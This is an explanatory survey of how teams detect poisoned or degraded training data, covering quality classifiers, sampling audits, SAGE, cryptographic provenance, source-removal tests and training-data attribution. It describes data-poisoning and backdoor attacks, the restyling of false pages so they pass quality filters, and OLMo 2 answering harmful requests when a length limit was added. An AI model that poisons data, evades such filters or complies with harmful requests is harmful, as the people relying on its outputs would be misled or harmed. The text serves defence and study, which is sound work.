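Web text has no labels to compare with a prediction. Many developers of language models instead score each page with a quality classifier and keep the highest-scoring pages. The classifier is a small model trained to tell a few good documents from ordinary web text. *AboutMe* (2024) describes such filters as scoring a text's similarity to chosen "high quality" collections.

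Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that similarity is only half of it. Their classifier turns each document into 384 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good collection and on the ordinary web. A document that is ten times as likely in the good collection scores 10/11, or 0.91. One that is common in both scores only 0.5, however closely it resembles good text. The filter therefore selects documents that are both close to the good collection and far from the bulk of the web.

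The formula has no term for factual accuracy. If an encyclopedia article is changed only to name Copenhagen as the capital of France, its style and subject stay the same, and its score stays almost the same. An ideal classifier could penalise the error if such errors were rarer in the good collection than on the web. But a real classifier probably won't detect it, because 384 numbers for a whole document can hold little information about individual facts.

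Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the classifier's scores behave like a general measure of quality, though they didn't test false statements. For comparison, they made text of varying quality by shuffling the words in some of the documents. Models trained on less shuffled text usually did better than models trained on more shuffled text, even when tested on the more shuffled text. The classifier's scores produced no such pattern. The researchers conclude that the classifier measures something narrower than general quality, close to similarity of style or subject. Models trained on the text the filters selected still did better on exam questions, so the filters aren't useless.

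Style alone can change a filter's decision. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) prompted a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three widely used classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5.

| Mean score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
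|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| After rewriting | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

With a pass mark of 3, rewriting moved between 5% and just over 7% of the documents from rejected to accepted. It also raised the average score in all 26 subject areas. Some pages may have become clearer, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake. But a propagandist can use a language model to rewrite a false page in the same way for very little money.

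Part of this weakness comes from the large language model whose ratings the classifiers learn to copy. On 100 documents, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap is probably smaller for typical pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

To find falsehoods, a team has to compare a page's claims with a trusted source, and a quality score can't replace that comparison. The medical study used a similar method, checking a model's output against a database of known relations.

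### Checking a sample by hand

A team can measure target accuracy directly if it checks a random sample against the truth. Suppose 1% of the records are wrong. Each randomly chosen record is right with a probability of 0.99, so $n$ records are all right with a probability of $0.99^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the team needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

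which means 299 records. For any large dataset, the number depends on the share of errors and hardly at all on the dataset's size.

| Share of records that are wrong | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

Checking 299 photo labels takes a day's work or less. The last row corresponds to the experiment in which one of every 100,000 training tokens was medical misinformation. Fact-checking 300,000 web pages to find one such case is impractical.

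Finding one error in a sample of 299 records proves that the dataset isn't perfect, but it doesn't prove that 1% of the records are wrong, since the result is compatible with any error rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%. It doesn't prove sabotage either, because widely used test sets have 3.3% wrong labels on average, and at that rate a sample of 299 would almost certainly contain an error even if nobody had tampered with the data. It also doesn't show whether the other errors are scattered or consistent, which matters more for the harm they do.

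If 1% or more of a dataset's records were wrong, a random sample of 299 would contain no errors at most 5% of the time. Finding no errors in such a sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But a dataset of a million records could still contain several thousand false ones, and a saboteur could have placed them all in one small group.

To detect sabotage, a team has to notice a rise in its error rate, which takes a large sample. Suppose the team knows that 3.3% of its labels are normally wrong, and a saboteur raises the rate to 4.3%. The team would have to check about 2,200 records to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This calculation assumes that the team knows its normal error rate precisely, which few teams do.

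Sampling each label separately can help if the false records carry a rare label. If the vehicle-sound experiment had relabelled cars as "truck", a small sample of the few recordings with that label would have revealed the change. But the 48 altered recordings were trucks relabelled as "car", so they made up less than 1% of a very large group. To find them with a small sample, an auditor would have to sample real trucks, which requires already knowing the correct labels.

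All these figures assume that the inspector makes no mistakes. If an inspector wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels, a sample of 299 will show about three errors even if every label is correct.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Verified records can be used to search for altered ones as well as to estimate a rate. In *SAGE*, another October paper, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) used 22 verified images to search the other 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Twenty were clean, two from each class, and an attacker had altered the other two. The attacks left every label correct and changed the pixels so slightly that people could hardly notice. Each of the main tests included 500 altered images, 1% of the data.

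Han and colleagues first trained a network on a different dataset to place similar images close together. They then scored each unverified image $i$ by a weighted vote of the verified ones:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a clean one, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of the two images' features, and τ controls how quickly the weight grows with similarity. Images that scored 0.5 or more were removed. With two altered examples and twenty clean ones, an image has to be much more similar to the altered examples than to the clean ones to reach that score.

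SAGE was tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks designed to make a model misclassify one chosen image. On average, it found 480 to 500 of the 500 altered images. It also removed 272 to 506 clean images, which were at most about 1% of all clean images but 35% to 51% of the images it removed. When only 1% of records are bad, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

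Other methods did much worse. A neighbour check called Deep k-NN found at most 219 of the 500 altered images. EPIC, which needs no verified examples, removed about 20,000 images in its worst tests but found fewer than 60 of the altered ones.

SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, it found about half of the altered images. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered their success rates from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

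In the CIFAR-10 tests of gradient matching, an attack on networks trained from scratch, accuracy on clean images fell by about five points after cleaning. Removing 2% of the images should cause a smaller drop. Accuracy fell just as far with Deep k-NN, which removed only about 200 images, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers trained the networks.

The bigger difficulty is obtaining the two altered examples. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of altered images. If 1% of the data is altered and inspectors recognise 14% of those images, they will need to check about 1,400 images to find two. The clean examples also need to be checked carefully, because a single altered image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one older detector perform worse than guessing.

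Mislabelled huskies would be far easier to verify, since anyone who knows dogs could check them. But Han and colleagues tested only attacks with correct labels. The high recall may not hold for false labels, because an ordinary wrong label doesn't change the image, and SAGE compares only the images.

### Removing rare but correct records

Many detectors flag unusual records as suspicious, which can include rare records that are correct. Suppose a team deletes the 5% of records with the highest loss from a dataset of 100,000 that includes 500 photos of Arctic wolves. The model was trained on few white wolves, so half of those photos may be among the 5,000 records deleted. The retrained model's overall accuracy would hardly reveal the missing photos.

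SAGE mistakenly removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues gave it the same number of verified clean images from each class. When they drew the verified images at random instead, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200, presumably because some classes had no verified example for their clean images to resemble.

Text filters have the same bias. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialect and colloquial language. A local history page written in such language may be the only accurate one on its subject. If a filter removes it, a single false page on that subject would be the dataset's only account of it.

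A saboteur could get a team to delete rare cases from its own data by adding enough odd but harmless records that the team tightens its filter. Confident learning reduces this risk somewhat because it sets a separate threshold for each class, but this doesn't protect a rare group within a class.

Instead of deleting flagged records, people can correct them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling is often imperfect and may leave errors in place or add new ones, so the checkers have to be better than the original annotators. Relabelling also takes time. For the attack on dogs and cats, the prototype check flagged 3,432 images to catch 90% of the false labels. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 57 hours and could save the 2,082 correctly labelled images from deletion.

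## How well provenance records reveal degraded data

Provenance is the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. For a photo, it might give the supplier, the delivery date, the annotator who chose the label, and every later change and who made it. A team can use these records to divide the dataset into groups and find out which group the errors come from, but the records can't show that a label is wrong.

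### Hashes, signatures and logs

Provenance records are useful only if a saboteur can't change them undetected. The basic protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single label gives a completely different one.

One hash for a whole table shows only that something has changed, while a hash for each record shows which records changed. If an insider falsifies 7,600 of 100,000 labels, as in the earlier example, hashes for each record let the team list the 7,600 that no longer match and ignore the rest. If there are only two possible labels, the team can also recover the old ones by switching each changed label and checking that the hash matches again. To restore altered text, it would need a copy of the original.

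An insider who can edit the labels may also be able to replace the stored hashes. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for an altered file. A signature doesn't help if the saboteur has a secret key or if the signer doesn't check the data.

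An append-only log keeps the history of changes. New entries go at the end, and each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If someone alters entry 40 in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash, and even that fails if an outsider has kept a copy of a recent hash.

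This protection starts only when someone makes the first hash. If an annotator has already labelled a husky "wolf", the false label will pass every later check. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a proposal from Microsoft Research, uses such cryptographic checks instead of statistical detectors, and applies them to the training software and the finished model as well as the data. This should work well against an intruder who alters stored data, but not against a supplier who delivers bad data under their own name.

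### The 2025 guidance

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting AI data. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to sign the original data, have each person sign their own revisions, and keep everything in a signed, append-only database. Lasting changes to a record are documented and added as new entries. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the team should abort the run and audit the data.

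The main measures bear differently on edited records and blended sources:

| Measure | Edited records | Blended sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, checked at download | Reveal any change after hashing | Little use, because a poor dataset matches its own hash | Don't show whether the original was right |
| Signed revisions | Show whose key signed each edit | Show who supplied the data | The signer may be careless or dishonest |
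| Append-only log | Preserves the history of each record | Can preserve the source of each record | Doesn't cover errors made before the log began |
| Verification before accepting data | Too early to catch later edits | Can keep a poor source out | Only as good as the checks |
| Certificate from the supplier | Doesn't cover edits by the buyer's staff | Makes someone answerable | Covers only known problems |

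The certificate is the weakest of these, because a supplier who has never looked for errors can honestly certify that the data is free of "known compromised data". Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a picture or other file. According to the guidance, they show where the file came from and how people edited it, but not whether its content is true.

Public web data is harder to protect. According to an analysis cited in the guidance, Wikipedia's scheduled copies could have captured malicious edits in as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The guidance recommends copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them. Ordinary crawled pages have no agreed original to hash, and legitimate pages change all the time. For these pages, the guidance suggests trusting a claim only if it appears on many websites, such as the same caption with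 the same picture. But the Pravda network publishes the same material on many sites, so a developer would have to count independent sources instead of web addresses.

European law will make some of this guidance compulsory. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the origin of their data and keep it as free of errors as possible, and Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

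### Sampling each source

The blended dataset described earlier has 80,000 records that are 98% accurate and 20,000 that are 60% accurate. If an auditor checks 300 records at random without knowing their sources, about 29 will be wrong. The auditor can tell from this that the dataset as a whole is poor, but not what to do about it.

If the auditor instead checks 150 records from each source, about 3 from the good source and 60 from the bad one will be wrong, so the auditor can identify the bad source with the same amount of work.

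Most of the benefit comes from knowing the source rather than from drawing equal samples. A random sample of 300 with the sources marked would also be conclusive, with about 240 records and 5 errors from the good source and about 60 records and 24 errors from the bad one. Equal samples become important when the bad source is small. If it supplied only 1,000 of the 100,000 records, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of its records.

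For edited records, the team can use the log to group them by details such as the account that last changed each label. This is usually more useful than grouping by supplier, because all 100,000 records may come from the same one. If one insider made the 7,600 false changes under his own account, checking 50 of his changes would expose him. If he spread the false changes over several colleagues' accounts and mixed them with honest corrections, the team would need many more checks.

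### Training with and without each source

A team can also test a source by its effect on the model, which takes less labelling. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed this method in 2017 for an attacker who wants to make a model so inaccurate that nobody can use it. They call it the first defence to use provenance for filtering out poisoned data before a model goes into service. It needs a clean reference set and works as follows:

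1. Group the other records by source, such as the sensor or user account that produced them.
2. Train one model on all of these records, and another on all except one group.
3. Test both models on the clean reference set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group. Then test the next group on the records that remain.

A field already in the data can serve as the source, without a special database. For example, a criminal who wants to mislead a fraud detector can misreport a card transaction, but he can't change which account it appears on, so the account number serves as the source.

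Testing groups takes far fewer training runs than testing individual records, and a group's combined effect is easier to see. Baracaldo and colleagues compared their method with calibrated RONI, an older defence that judges records by their individual effects. They simulated devices that each contributed the same number of records, either all good or all poisoned. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of a two-class model with 50 records per device:

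| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Source test | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

The source test helped greatly when the attack was large, but did slightly worse than no defence when only 10% of devices were compromised, probably because of false alarms. The rule discards a group after any fall in accuracy, so one extra mistake on the reference set can remove all the records from an uncompromised device. A sensible team would discard a group only if the fall were too large to be chance.

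The results are inconsistent when more than half the devices are compromised. With 100 records per device, neither defence helped once half the devices were compromised, but with 50 records the source test still raised accuracy from 50% to 83%. The test also did better with 50% of devices compromised than with 30%, which suggests a good deal of luck.

The reference set also has to be fairly large. In another test, with 200 poisoned records among 1,000, the method needed at least 120 clean records to do better than no defence and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison. Other defences need even more. Han and colleagues cite one that by default needs 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

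These results all came from small datasets, where a bad source does obvious damage. On the blend of 80,000 and 20,000 records, the source test could easily fail. By the earlier estimate for random errors, adding the bad source lowers the effective sample size by 11%. If a model's avoidable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, that error rises by only about 6%, say from 2.0 to 2.1 percentage points. A reference set of 300 records is too small to detect this difference, though checking 300 records by hand would easily identify the bad source.

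Training tests are more useful when the labels are correct but the source is unsuitable, as with the merged COVID-19 scans. A model trained without the children's scans should do better on a reference set of adult scans from a hospital.

### Testing without clean data

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for teams that have no clean reference set. It puts half of each source's records into the training data and half into the evaluation data. When it tests a source, it leaves that source's records out of the evaluation as well, so a bad source can't influence its own test.

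They show why this matters with a simple simulation. The right answer is usually 1 when a number $x$ is above zero and 0 when it is below. A bad source adds 20 records with $x = 1$ and 10 with $x = 10$, all labelled 0. The model trained on all the data puts the boundary at 2.84, and the model trained without the bad source puts it at −0.20, close to the correct value of 0.

The better model still scores lower than the bad model if the bad source's records stay in the evaluation data. It correctly outputs 1 for $x = 1$, but this doesn't match the false labels, so it scores 78%, compared with 82% for the bad model. Without those records, it scores 93%.

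This version compares each source with the rest of the data, so it depends on most of the other sources being right. If several suppliers label huskies as wolves, their records will count against an honest supplier. Baracaldo and colleagues report no test of this version other than the simulation.

### When two sources share an error

Removing one source at a time can miss an error that several sources share. Suppose honest suppliers provide 100 husky photos labelled "dog", and two dishonest suppliers each provide 150 labelled "wolf". Removing either dishonest supplier still leaves 150 "wolf" labels to 100 "dog" labels, so the model keeps making the same mistake and both suppliers pass the test, even though removing both would correct it.

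Influence scores have the same weakness for individual records. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, assumes that the effect of removing a set of records is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the husky example, removing any one record has no effect, but removing them all has a large effect.

Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting with clean data and adding one source at a time, though they didn't test this. If the team started with the 100 correct photos, either dishonest supplier's photos alone would put "wolf" in the majority, and that supplier would fail the test. But the team would first need enough clean data to train a reasonable model.

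*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for organisations that train a model together without showing each other their records. It starts from one misclassified input and searches for the data owners responsible, without removing any data.

The method uses gradients, which give the direction in which training on a record moves the model's parameters. Let $g_t(z)$ be the gradient of training record $z$ at a saved stage $t$ of training, and $g_t(\hat z)$ the gradient of the failure. If the two point the same way, training on the record made the failure more likely. The score of owner $i$ is

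$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k(D_i)}\ \sum_t \eta_t \cos\big(g_t(z),\, g_t(\hat z)\big)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and the outer sum covers only the $k$ most suspicious of the owner's records $D_i$. An average over all the records would hide a few bad ones among thousands of good ones. For a given model, a record's score also doesn't depend on whether another owner has a copy of it.

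Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten owners and compared their method with an unlearning method, which approximately removes each owner's data from the finished model. The table shows the share of dishonest owners that each method identified when the attacker mislabelled one subgroup of images. At the threshold used, each method should wrongly flag about one honest owner in 1,000.

| Dishonest owners | Unlearning | UTrace |
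|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 72% |
| 2 | 55% | 63% |
| 3 | 20% | 47% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% |

Unlearning was better against a single dishonest owner, but spreading the same attack over four owners nearly defeated it and removed most of UTrace's power. Both methods still usually ranked the dishonest owners near the top, so an investigator who used the ranking to decide whose records to inspect would do much better than these figures.

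An attack that left every label correct was harder to trace. When four owners were dishonest, neither method identified any of them at this threshold. The experiments also concern attackers who want specific mistakes, so each investigation can start from a particular failure. A general loss of accuracy produces many unrelated mistakes, some of which ordinary models make anyway.

### From a failure back to its labels

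In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an open language model, normally refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, but it had almost never done so before its last stage of training.

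That stage used 378,341 preference pairs, each with one answer for the model to prefer and one to avoid. The developers had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the other refused it. These wrong labels came from the automatic grading rather than deliberate sabotage.

To find them, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity for both answers in a pair and subtracted one from the other. They did the same for a harmful and a harmless answer to the prompts that caused the fault, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences agreed. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one by a language model that judged how toxic the answers were. Then they removed the top pairs in each ranking and trained again, which is the only direct proof that the pairs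 were to blame. These are the resulting rates of harmful answers:

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Language model as judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Internal activity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Their method gave the best result only when they removed 30,000 pairs. When they removed 3,000, asking a language model which answers were toxic worked better, although it cost about $500 for the whole dataset, compared with $30 for their method. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, warns that researchers may overlook such simple alternatives.

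Xiao and Aranguri also tried swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the 30,000 pairs instead of deleting the pairs. This cut the rate to 1.7%, but swapping the answers in 30,000 random pairs cut it to 5.0%, so part of the improvement probably didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered scores on a mathematics test by about four points.

Filtering by provenance worked at least as well as any of these methods. The dataset recorded which model had written each answer, and some models wrote far more than their share of the suspicious ones. Removing everything from the four worst models lowered the rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how the models were ranked, with no clear loss in mathematics performance. This may have removed many more than 30,000 pairs, since four models would account for about 76,000 if all 20 had contributed equally. A team with plenty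 of data could accept that, but a team with a small dataset would lose a lot of good data to remove a few thousand wrong labels.

Retraining for each source also takes a lot of compute. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which values data by its effect on a model, therefore supplements such tests with estimated influence scores, averaged over up to five documents per source. Five documents may be enough to recognise a source that is bad throughout, but if only 1% of a source's documents are false, a random sample of five will miss them all 95% of the time.

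### How complete the records are

All these methods depend on knowing where the data came from, and public datasets often lack this information. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time. A licence is one of the easiest facts to record, so the history of individual records is unlikely to be better documented.

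In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the missing history of reinforcement-learning data, which pairs problems with answer keys. They collected 1,450,827 records and looked for each problem's original source, such as a website or competition. A program hashed each problem and searched the datasets in order of release for the same hash.

Exact matching fails when someone has reworded a problem, for instance by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one. The researchers therefore used a language model to search for problems with similar meanings, and checked the matches by hand. If too many records remained unmatched, they looked for further source datasets and repeated the search. They traced over 99.7% of the records to 20 original sources.

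Missing provenance can sometimes be recovered, but this case was favourable because mathematics problems are distinctive and most of the datasets are public. Even so, the work relied heavily on manual inspection, and some early papers and datasets are no longer available. Most of the material in a web-scale collection has no comparably small set of originals to match it against.

The reconstruction also showed that many datasets are mostly variants of the same few sources, so a team that buys five of them as a safeguard may get the same wrong answer from all five. Comparing copies can expose an error if the answers differ, and Huang and colleagues include this kind of consistency in their score for dataset quality. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because every copy may have inherited the original mistake.

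They also trained a separate model on each original source and checked which of that source's problems it could solve before and after training. This shows what a model learns from a source, but not whether the source is accurate. If a source's answer key is wrong, a model that learns to repeat the wrong answers will appear to have improved.
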